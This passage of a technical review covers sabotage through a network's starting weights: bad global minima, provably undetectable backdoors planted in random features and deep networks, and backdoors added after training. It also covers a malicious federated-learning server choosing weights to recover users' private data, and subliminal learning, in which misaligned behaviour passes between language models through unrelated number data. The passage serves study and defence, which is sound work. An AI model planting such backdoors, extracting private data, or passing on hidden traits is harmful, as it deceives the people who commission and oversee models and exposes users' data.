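Reordering prevents a network from learning its training data well. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found starting points from which networks learn their training data perfectly but generalise badly. They wanted to know whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is responsible for finding solutions that generalise, and were not studying sabotage.

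In one experiment, a network was first trained on images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and the resulting weights were then used as the starting point for training on the correct labels. An attacker would need the images or similar ones to do this, though not their correct labels, which is more knowledge than reordering the weights requires. The weights also move far from their initial random values, so comparing them with the expected distribution would probably reveal the tampering.

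Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of image classifier on four datasets, with five seeds for each combination. With plain SGD, the networks generally reached 100% training accuracy from either kind of start, but test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower when the starting weights came from training on random labels. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous steps to each step.

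| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each of the three techniques repaired most of the damage on its own, and together they repaired all of it. This agrees with Das and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned training recipe removes the effect of the starting scale.

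How far the weights moved helps to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the starting and final weights by the size of the final weights. From the bad start, this ratio was about 0.2 for ResNet18 with plain SGD, which made only small corrections to the memorised solution. With all three techniques, it was about 12. By the triangle inequality, the starting weights must then have been at least about 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the large ratio reflects the weights shrinking during training.

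Liu and colleagues attributed this escape to explicit regularisation, techniques that favour simpler solutions. In the NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer objected that a large learning rate alone might have the same effect and that earlier work had already shown that such bad solutions exist. The meta-reviewer asked for a weaker claim about regularisation and pointed out that the effect of regularisation can depend on the learning rate when a network uses batch normalisation.

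The momentum result supports the reviewer's objection. At the strength Liu and colleagues used, momentum makes steps up to ten times longer when gradients keep pointing the same way, and it repaired almost all the damage without weight decay or augmentation. Larger steps may therefore explain part of what they attributed to regularisation. The evidence that the bad solutions exist is stronger. In a replication report also titled *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues rewrote the code in another framework and confirmed the main result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Their measurements of weight size did not match the original ones.

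### Large transformers

Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested transformers, so we can only infer from the attacks' mechanisms how they would affect large language models.

The reordering attack, as published, would probably work poorly on transformers. It depends on mostly positive inputs, but standard layer normalisation shifts the values in each token's vector to average zero. A unit with only negative weights is then about as likely to respond as any other. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions, which still pass some gradient for most negative inputs, and skip connections carry the signal past a damaged branch. Batch normalisation should offer similar protection in image networks when it comes before the ReLU, because it recentres each unit's values. A developer who added it as a routine fix could remove the damage without finding the cause.

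Transformers could still be sabotaged at initialisation. An attacker could design a different arrangement for them, and a bad start is already known to cause rank collapse, which can keep some of their weights from learning. Few developers can afford to repeat a large run to find out whether a poor result came from the seed, the data or tampering. But they can estimate the loss to expect from trial runs on smaller models, so a large drop in performance would probably attract attention.

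Liu and colleagues' result is also unlikely to apply directly to pre-training. A language model that sees most of its training text only once is unlikely to fit it perfectly while failing on new text, so a bad start would more likely slow down learning. Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions in which the damage persisted. It often uses a small dataset, a low learning rate and relatively few steps, which limits how far the weights move from their starting values. A saboteur who wants the effect to survive training therefore has a better chance by tampering with a published pre-trained model than with the random weights drawn before pre-training.

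## Backdoors hidden in the random draw

Lowering a model's accuracy gives a saboteur no control over it. To gain control, a dishonest trainer can try to plant a backdoor, so that the model performs as well as an honestly trained one but also responds to a secret that only the trainer knows. Planting one usually means altering the training data or the finished weights. In some training procedures, however, part of the random draw remains in the finished model. The trainer can then plant the backdoor just by replacing the random numbers with specially prepared ones, while still using the agreed architecture, data and optimiser and following every step.

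This risk arises mainly when one party trains a model for another. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on cases it already knows, but it cannot test every possible application. The company could therefore secretly sell applicants a way to get approved by changing the last digits of the amount they request.

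### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparison with honest training. An examiner receives a model and has to decide whether it came from the honest procedure or the backdoored one. With black-box access, the examiner can only choose inputs and observe the outputs, while white-box access also reveals the complete model, including every weight.

A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags models without a backdoor. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size n, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power. A computer with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

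Statistical undetectability puts a limit on every test, however long it runs. The measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models. If their densities are ρ₀ and ρ₁, it is

d = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx

This is the largest advantage any test can achieve. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. If someone picks one of the two at random and tosses it once, the best guess about which coin it was is right 55% of the time. In general, the best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2.

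Black-box undetectability is easier to achieve than white-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. But an examiner who reads the weights may find the check. A backdoor in the random draw adds nothing to the network, so it can remain hidden even from an examiner with white-box access.

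### Random features

Goldwasser and colleagues planted their main white-box backdoor in a method called random Fourier features. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The weights gᵢ come from a normal distribution, and the shifts bᵢ are also random. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, so the hidden layer's weights stay at their starting values.

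They proved that the trainer can instead draw the hidden weights from a distribution that depends on a secret pattern and that no efficient test can distinguish from the normal one. When someone who knows the pattern adds it to an input, the cosines change sign, which reverses the classifier's decision. This works however the trainer sets the output weights, even with methods designed to resist such manipulation. The pattern can alter as few as about d^ε of an input's d numbers, where ε is any positive constant. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is about 10 numbers.

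The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The task is to distinguish normally distributed points from points that cluster in thin parallel layers whose direction is secret. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution would lead to efficient quantum algorithms for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore undermine much of that cryptography.

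A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers, which the client could supply or several parties could generate jointly.

Planting the backdoor does not seem to require specialised tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard numerical libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, which is good evidence that the construction is practical. They ran statistical tests on the weights and the models' behaviour and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. This is only weak evidence of undetectability, because they ran a few standard tests and undetectability means that no efficient test can distinguish the models. They also used an approximation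 of the required distribution by default and did not attempt to reproduce the hardness argument.

### Limits of the random-feature backdoor

The white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues cover networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Besides the cosine network, they gave a similar construction for ReLU networks that relies on a different hardness assumption. They left open whether either backdoor would survive if the client continued to train the whole network.

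The secret is also easy to discover. The holder adds the same pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the pattern and use the backdoor themselves.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more fundamental objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the cosine network, an outsider without the secret can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its holder no advantage over outsiders.

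Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input, about d^ε, than naturally occurring adversarial examples, which need about √d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is 10 compared with 100. But the earlier results they cite for √d show only that a typical input has an adversarial example within roughly that distance, and do not rule out much closer ones in a particular network. The comparison therefore does not answer the objection. A proof that a backdoor gives its holder special power must also establish a limit on what everyone else can do.

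### Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove such a limit for a different kind of adversarial example. Their secret holder can take any input and produce a different one to which the model gives almost exactly the same output. They call such a pair a collision. The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent, normally distributed weights. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
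- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. Their distortion is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest, so a distortion of 1 means that they scale all distances equally.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Some real systems resemble this. Random compression is an established way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, and other researchers limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust. The proof also uses the second condition. If the later layers cannot merge points that are far apart, any collision must already be present after the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies.

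Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by comparing how close a collision each side can achieve:

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output difference for pairs made with the secret)

A strength above 1 means that the secret gives its holder something no efficient outsider can match. With n inputs, a first layer of width m and distortion β, the theorem states that the trainer can plant a backdoor with

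strength of at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

distance from honest training of at most about √(m/n)

where the distance is the total variation distance between complete descriptions of the two models, including all the weights. (Both formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors.)

The trainer departs from honest training only in how they generate the first layer's random numbers. After that, they use the same data and the same kind of updates as an honest trainer. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the finished models are at least as hard to distinguish as their initial first layers.

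The theorem's limit on detection holds without any assumption about computing power. The strength depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, because an outsider with unlimited time could find the secret by trying every possibility. A breakthrough in solving these problems would let outsiders find their own collisions in the deep network. In the cosine network, undetectability depends on such problems, so the same breakthrough could expose that backdoor.

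### What the theorem gives for one network

Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels, so that n = 4,096, and the first layer reduces it to m = 64 numbers. If the distortion is 1, the strength is about

2⁶⁴ / √(4,096 × 64) = 2⁶⁴ / 2⁹ = 2⁵⁵

and the distance is about √(64/4,096) = 1/8.

A strength of 2⁵⁵ is about 36 million billion. If the closest collision an efficient outsider could find had outputs 1 unit apart, every pair made with the secret would have outputs less than 10⁻¹⁶ apart.

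A distance of 1/8 means that no test, even with unlimited computing power, can have an advantage above 12.5 percentage points. An examiner given one model, with even odds that it is backdoored, can be right at most 56.25% of the time. This is little better than guessing, but the advantage is far from negligible by cryptographic standards.

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the limit on detection is nearly tight. The squared weights of a backdoored first layer have a slightly smaller sum on average, which an examiner can check quickly. For this network, the expected sum falls by about 64 from 262,144, but the sum varies between honest draws with a standard deviation of about 724, so a test based on it would be right about 52% of the time. If the same trainer backdoored about 500 models with independent draws, their average sum would be two standard errors below the honest value, which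 would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The next table applies the formulas to other first-layer widths, again with n = 4,096 and a distortion of 1.

| Width of first layer (m) | Compression (n/m) | Strength | Distance from honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 2²⁴⁸ | 0.06 |
| 64 | 64 | 2⁵⁵ | 0.13 |
| 256 | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

More compression makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect, but the model loses information about its input. A designer who wants an accurate model may therefore choose a width at which the theorem guarantees little. At a width of 512, the guaranteed strength is below 1, which is too low to prove that the secret has any value. For a fixed width, a trainer can make the backdoor stronger than the formula allows, but it is then no longer guaranteed to be statistically undetectable.

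The later layers can also greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. Leaky ReLU, for example, meets the second condition and multiplies negative values by a small slope. With the common slope of 0.01, each layer can multiply the distortion in the bound by 100. Eight such layers would reduce the guaranteed strength from 2⁵⁵ to about 4, even if their weight matrices added no distortion.

Numerical precision is another limit. The proof assumes that numbers can have as many digits as necessary, but the usual 32-bit format holds only about 24 significant binary digits, so rounding would remove most of an advantage of 2⁵⁵.

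### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST to show that a working network can meet the three conditions. Its frozen first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture, instead of classifying the picture directly. A final layer with ten outputs, one per class, would compress its input and break the second condition.

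A simple classifier that used these embeddings reached about 89% test accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed the embedding much less than switching to a picture of another ankle boot. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the distance can be smaller by orders of magnitude, depending on how much risk of detection the trainer accepts. They enlarged the pattern to make its effect on the picture easier to see, and made the pictures greyer to keep the changed pixels within the valid range. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

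The demonstration supports the claim that such networks can learn a useful task. It does not test the theorem's guarantees, because the compression is only about three to one. At this size, the formulas give a strength of about 0.02 and a distance of about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees neither that the secret is valuable nor that it is well hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual distance for future work.

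Bogdanov and colleagues tested strength separately on single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted pattern produced outputs of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in size. The best results from three other search algorithms were between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A standard test on the weights of one such layer also detected no departure from a normal distribution. The backdoors in these layers were much stronger than the theorem allows, and the researchers acknowledge that backdoors this strong cannot be statistically undetectable. They think that efficient tests may still fail to find these backdoors, but they have not proved it.

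It is also unclear how much harm a collision can do. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. But in the theorem, the secret changes each pixel by only one brightness level, which people would hardly notice, and most users would want a model to treat the two images the same way. Collisions are more dangerous when someone relies on the model to give different inputs different outputs, for example to check whether a file has changed. This backdoor also does not let its holder choose the output, whereas the backdoor in the cosine network reverses the classifier's decision.

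### The secret as proof of ownership

An honest trainer can use the same construction to prove where a model came from. The trainer keeps the pattern secret until a dispute arises and then reveals it. Anyone can then check, with two queries and no access to the weights, that the model gives almost identical outputs on the pattern and on an all-zero input. Under the same hardness assumption, nobody else could have found such a pattern efficiently, even with the full model.

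Once the trainer has revealed the pattern, others can copy it, so this simple proof works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove repeatedly that they know the pattern without revealing it. The proof also identifies who generated the first layer, not who trained the rest. If someone kept that layer and trained new layers after it that met the second condition, the original pattern would still produce collisions.

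### Models with a trained first layer

Most ordinary models fail to meet at least two of the three conditions. Training changes their first layer, and their later layers often discard information. ReLU, for instance, can map different inputs to the same output. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a trainer can plant a lasting backdoor in the starting weights of a typical image classifier or language model.

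Training the first layer would probably remove most of the backdoor's strength. The secret works because its effects on each first-layer unit cancel almost perfectly. In the example with 4,096 inputs, if training changes every first-layer weight by a random amount of about 0.01 (1% of its typical size), the secret pattern changes the layer's output by about 5. An outsider can change the output by about 8 by altering a single pixel by one brightness level, so knowing the secret helps very little. If the weights change by only 0.0001, the secret still gives roughly a hundredfold advantage, which is a tiny fraction of 2⁵⁵.

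But real updates are not random. The gradient for a first-layer unit is proportional to its input, so training would disturb a pattern less if it had little in common with the training data. It is an open question whether a trainer could exploit this. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent. But the conversion adds structure to the network, so the proof does not show that a backdoor can both survive training and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

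### Backdoors added after training

Two papers from May 2026 extend the idea to modern image classifiers by changing the weights after training, so they are evidence about the risk of downloading a finished model, not about the random draw.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, their trigger produced the attacker's chosen class more than 93% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They also added random noise to the weights and proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce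 such noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy clean model behaves like the original, so a sound detector should accept it. Their proof is convincing for detectors that must accept harmless noise, but an examiner who treats any unusual noise as suspicious could reject both models.

Eggen and colleagues use no such reference model, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They tested it on ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four image datasets, and the trigger worked between 85% and 100% of the time. In some cases the backdoor contributed little. One trigger worked on 96% of images in the clean vision transformer and on all of them in the backdoored one. Another trigger, though, never worked on the clean model but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

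## Effects of starting weights on data privacy and adversarial robustness

Someone who sets a network's weights may be able to use them to expose other people's training data. This risk is clearest in federated learning, where a model learns from data that stays on its users' devices. A central server sends the current weights to some users. Each computes the gradient on a batch of their own data and sends it back. The server averages these gradients, updates the weights and starts another round. Promoters of federated learning often describe it as private because only gradients leave the device.

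### How a gradient can contain an input

Take one ReLU unit in the first layer, with input x, weights w and bias b. Before the activation function, its value is y = w·x + b. If y is positive, the gradients of the loss L are

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x

The weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by the bias gradient, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the bias gradient is 0.04. The user sends 0.04 for the bias and 0.008, 0.036 and 0.020 for the weights. The server divides each of the three weight gradients by 0.04 to recover the pixels.

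For a batch of examples, the user sends the average gradient. Examples that don't activate a ReLU unit add nothing to its gradient, so if only one example activates the unit, the server recovers that example perfectly, however large the batch. If several activate it, the division returns a mixture of them.

Gradients can leak training examples even with ordinary random weights. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, tested networks with 1,000 units in the layer that leaks and batches of 100 examples. A server that only read the gradients could recover about 22% of the photographs in an ImageNet batch without error.

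### Choosing weights that leak more

A dishonest server can do better by choosing weights that make each unit respond to very few inputs. Suppose each of B examples activates a unit with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one of them does is

B · p · (1 − p)^(B−1)

For a batch of 100, this probability is about 8 in 10²⁹ if p is 0.5, and 37% if p is 0.01. Random weights leak far more than the first figure suggests, probably because real examples resemble each other, so some units respond to nearly all of them and others to almost none.

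The weights that Boenisch and colleagues chose came close to the second figure. On ImageNet, about 66% of the units responded to at least one image in the batch, and 51% of those responded to exactly one, or about 34% of all units. With ordinary random weights, only 4.4% of the active units responded to exactly one image. The table gives the share of a 100-example batch that the server recovered perfectly.

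| Data | Random weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 22% | 46% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 65% |

Many units reveal the same example. If the roughly 340 units that isolated an ImageNet image had been spread evenly at random over the batch, they would have covered about 97 of the 100 images instead of 46. Larger layers and smaller batches both help the server recover more examples. With 3,000 units, it recovered 57.9% of the images. With the same layer and 20 examples per batch, it recovered 64% of the ImageNet images and every MNIST image.

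The attack needs a fully connected ReLU layer that receives the whole input. In a convolutional network, the server must also set the earlier layers to pass the image through unchanged, and pooling layers, which shrink the image, lower the quality of the reconstructed copy. These requirements limit the attack only slightly, because the server normally chooses the architecture. The server can also send the chosen weights in any round and only to selected users, while everyone else continues to train the real model.

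### What users can do about it

Averaging gradients over more data makes a unit less likely to respond to only one example. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, the share of recovered images fell from 54% to 2%. In fully connected networks, training for longer on the user's device before replying to the server did not reduce recovery. For users with five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, the server recovered 58.4% of the images after one local epoch and 62.0% after five.

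Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the users' updates. But Boenisch and colleagues cite an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends most users weights that produce gradients of zero, so the sum contains only the target's update. Secure aggregation gives little protection against this attack unless users can check that they all received the same weights.

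Users can also add random noise. This is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the distribution of what a procedure releases. Who adds the noise matters:

- If the server is supposed to add it, a dishonest server can read the data first or leave the noise out.
- If each user adds enough to protect themselves, the guarantee holds whatever weights the server sends, but the model becomes much less accurate. Boenisch and colleagues say that this makes the method unpopular in practice.
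- If each user adds a little, the total can be enough to protect everyone. With 101 users, each adds noise with a tenth of the standard deviation needed. A server that isolates one user's update then faces only that tenth.

The compromise of having each user add a little noise thus fails in the same way as secure aggregation. Leaky ReLU would also prevent the server from isolating single examples, because it passes some gradient for every input, but users rarely choose the activation function. The evidence for large batches and averaging is only experimental, and Boenisch and colleagues recommend combining such measures with differential privacy.

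### Starting weights and noisy training

A finished model can also reveal whether a particular record was in its training data, even if everyone involved in the training was honest. The standard protection, DP-SGD, clips each gradient to a maximum size and then adds noise. Its privacy guarantee is the same for all starting weights. *Initialization Matters* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) omits clipping to measure how much the starting weights affect privacy.

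One measure of privacy leakage is the KL divergence between the distributions of weights that training produces on two datasets that differ in one record. If the divergence is 0.02, for example, any test of which dataset the trainer used has an advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of at most √(0.02/2), or ten percentage points. A bound on KL divergence is a weaker guarantee than standard differential privacy because it limits the average leak but allows rare large ones.

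If the noise has variance σ² and training lasts for a time T, the divergence is

(1/2σ²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖g_t − g′_t‖² dt

where g_t and g′_t are the gradients that the two datasets give at the same weights. Larger gradients usually leak more, and the starting weights determine how large the gradients are at first. Ye and colleagues proved an upper bound on the leak for linearised networks, the approximation that describes lazy training. For a network of L layers that are all as wide as the input, the bound is proportional to

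L under the He rule

L / 2^(L−1) under the LeCun rule

The LeCun rule sets the weight variance to 1/fan-in, half the He value. Increasing the depth from two layers to ten multiplies the He bound by five and divides the LeCun bound by about 51. The Glorot rule behaves like LeCun's, and the initialisation common in neural tangent kernel theory behaves like He's.

The LeCun bound improves because the signal's variance halves at every layer, as it did in the 30-layer network that failed to train. Early in training, a deep network with these starting weights leaks little partly because it has learned little. Ye and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They trained fully connected networks on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10 with noisy gradient descent and estimated the privacy loss from the gradients. After 20 epochs, extra depth beyond eight layers reduced the privacy loss under the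 LeCun and Glorot rules but not under the He rule. After 50 epochs, extra depth increased the privacy loss under every rule. Wider networks always leaked more.

They also proved that greater depth improves the bound on training error at a fixed level of privacy for linearised networks initialised with the LeCun and Glorot rules. Their main experiments measured privacy loss but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether practitioners would benefit.

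### Depth and average robustness

Starting weights can also affect how a model responds to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make it fail. These occur in ordinary networks without anyone having planted them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied a milder problem, the average change in a network's output when its input moves a small distance in a random direction. They proved upper bounds on this change for fully connected ReLU networks under lazy training. For L layers of width m, with d inputs and o outputs, the bounds per unit of distance are, without constant factors,

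He: √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

LeCun: the He bound multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2)

From these bounds, they concluded that depth helps average robustness under the LeCun rule and hurts it under the He and neural tangent kernel rules. How much depth matters depends on the width, as the formulas show for MNIST, with 784 inputs and ten outputs:

| Width | Layers | He bound | LeCun bound |
|---|---|---|---|
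| 1,024 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 0.8 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 16,384 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

Both bounds get worse with depth in the narrower network, but only the LeCun bound changes in the wider one. A bound can also rise without the network becoming more sensitive, so the measurements are more informative than the bounds. Zhu and colleagues trained networks of two to ten layers and found, as they had predicted, that sensitivity increased with depth under the He rule and decreased under LeCun's.

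However, a smaller change in output does not necessarily make a classifier harder to fool. A LeCun start is a He start with every weight divided by √2. Because these networks have no biases, this shrinks all the outputs by the same factor, and the largest stays the largest. Before training, the two networks therefore choose the same class for every input, so the same alterations change their decisions. Training could create a difference, but the bounds do not establish one. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that deep networks are hard to train from a LeCun start.

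Testing a network with random changes to its input also underestimates what an attacker can do. To first order, the worst change to a 784-pixel image moves a single output about 28 times (√784) as far as a typical random change of the same size.

### Fragility left over from the random start

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, asked whether a trained network inherits the sensitivity of its random starting weights. They analysed two-layer networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data. In lazy training, the final network is the starting function plus a correction. They concluded that the starting function does not affect the test error but adds all of its own sensitivity to the trained network, and that this harm is greatest when the starting weights are large. They report that simulations with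 450 inputs matched their formulas.

These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The formula behind them gives zero test error once the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs. A network with no test error computes the target function, so it must be exactly as sensitive as the target. Fragility from the starting weights could more plausibly survive when data is limited, because training then corrects the starting function mainly around the training examples and can leave it fragile elsewhere. Subtracting the network's initial output, as experimenters on lazy training often do, would remove this source of fragility.

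### Weight norm, training time and real attacks

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived a bound for worst-case attacks. If no activation function enlarges differences, changing the input by ε changes the output by at most ε times the product of the layers' weight norms, where a norm is the most that a layer's weights can stretch any input. They bounded each norm after t epochs using its starting value ‖W₀‖ and its value ‖W*‖ at the solution that training approaches. The result is

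ε × the product over all layers of (2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*‖)

Larger starting weights and longer training both raise this bound, but it gives almost no indication of the size of the risk. For two layers with all norms equal to 1, it reaches about 9.4 million times ε after ten epochs, although at the solution itself the output could change by at most ε. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate makes the bound grow much more slowly. They also show that the influence of the starting weights would fade if the loss were strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Real networks do not meet this condition, because their interchangeable hidden units give them many equally low points.

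Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and attacked them by changing up to 40% of the links. With normally distributed starting weights, a larger variance made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points for some of the strongest ones. Accuracy under attack peaked during training and then declined, while accuracy on unaltered data levelled off, so stopping early gave more robust models.

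They found a much larger difference in an ordinary network trained on MNIST. Four initialisation methods gave similar accuracy on clean images, but under an attack of strength 0.1 their accuracies differed by up to about 60 percentage points. The methods differ in both the scale and the structure of the weights, so this comparison cannot show whether scale or structure caused the gap.

### Compared with adversarial training

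Adversarial training is an established defence that trains the network on altered inputs, which an attack algorithm recomputes at every step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives typical results. On MNIST, accuracy was 98% on clean images and 91% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it was 87% on clean images and 53% with changes of up to 8/255. Ordinarily trained networks usually misclassify almost all images under attacks of these strengths.

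A gap of 60 points on MNIST is large even compared with these figures, but it is between good and bad starting weights under a weaker attack. It does not show that good starting weights could replace adversarial training, and Ennadir and colleagues' main experiments did not compare the two. A developer could use both, since choosing a better initialisation takes almost no extra work.

Starting weights also affect adversarial training. Shaeiri and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST failed from a random start when the allowed change to the input was much above 0.35, and that other random initialisations made little difference. When they started from a network already trained against changes of 0.3, five more epochs raised its accuracy against changes of 0.4 from 15% to 90%. Starting from a network trained without adversarial examples did not work.

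Gradually increasing the allowed change during a single run gave 91%, so the benefit seems to come from training on weaker attacks first. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the same approach raised accuracy against changes of 16/255 from 18% to 32% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87% to 75%.

These scores may be too high because the attack algorithm can miss the most harmful change. Shaeiri and colleagues could even train networks against changes of 0.5 or more, which are large enough for an attacker to turn every pixel the same grey. No classifier should do better than guessing on such images.

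## What models with a shared starting point pass on and reveal

If two models start from the same weights, one can later acquire the other's behaviours from data that seem unrelated to those behaviours, and an outsider can sometimes tell that the models are related. The shared weights may come from the same random draw or, more often in practice, from the same pre-trained model. Copies of a pre-trained model have much more in common, because they share the effects of pre-training as well as the original draw.

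### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model takes on a trait of the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data never mention the trait. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy answered "owl" when asked for its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

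The effect also appeared in a small network for classifying MNIST digits. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network had a few extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher was trained to match only these extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit or a label, but it classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A student with different random initial weights did not learn to classify the digits.

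Transfer between different language models mostly failed too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues reported that these two had the same initialisation.

### The first-order argument

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared start helps. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and f(θ) the outputs on a batch of inputs. Training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount D. If J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀, the teacher's outputs become approximately f(θ₀) + JD. The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance to those outputs. One gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by

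S = η JᵀJD

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

S · D = η ‖JD‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's training has changed the outputs on the student's training inputs, and it never moves away from the teacher, whatever those inputs are. If D was a small gradient step on some task, the student's loss on that task also falls, even if its training data are unrelated to the task.

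For example, if a model has two weights, one output and J = (1, 2), and training moves the teacher's weights by D = (0.3, 0), the teacher's output changes by 0.3. With η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.03, 0.06), and its inner product with D is 0.009. The step moves the student's first weight in the same direction as the teacher's, but it also changes the second weight, which did not change in the teacher.

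The shared start does two things in this argument. It makes the starting outputs cancel, so that the student's error contains only what the teacher learned. It also means that the same J that turned D into a change in outputs turns the student's error back into a change in weights. For a student that starts elsewhere, with outputs g and Jacobian K, the result is

S · D = η (KD) · (f(θ₀) − g + JD)

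which can be positive or negative. If K = (−1, 2) and g happens to equal f(θ₀), it is −0.009 in the example, and the student moves away from the teacher. Even a step along D might not help, because the same weight can do a different job in another network.

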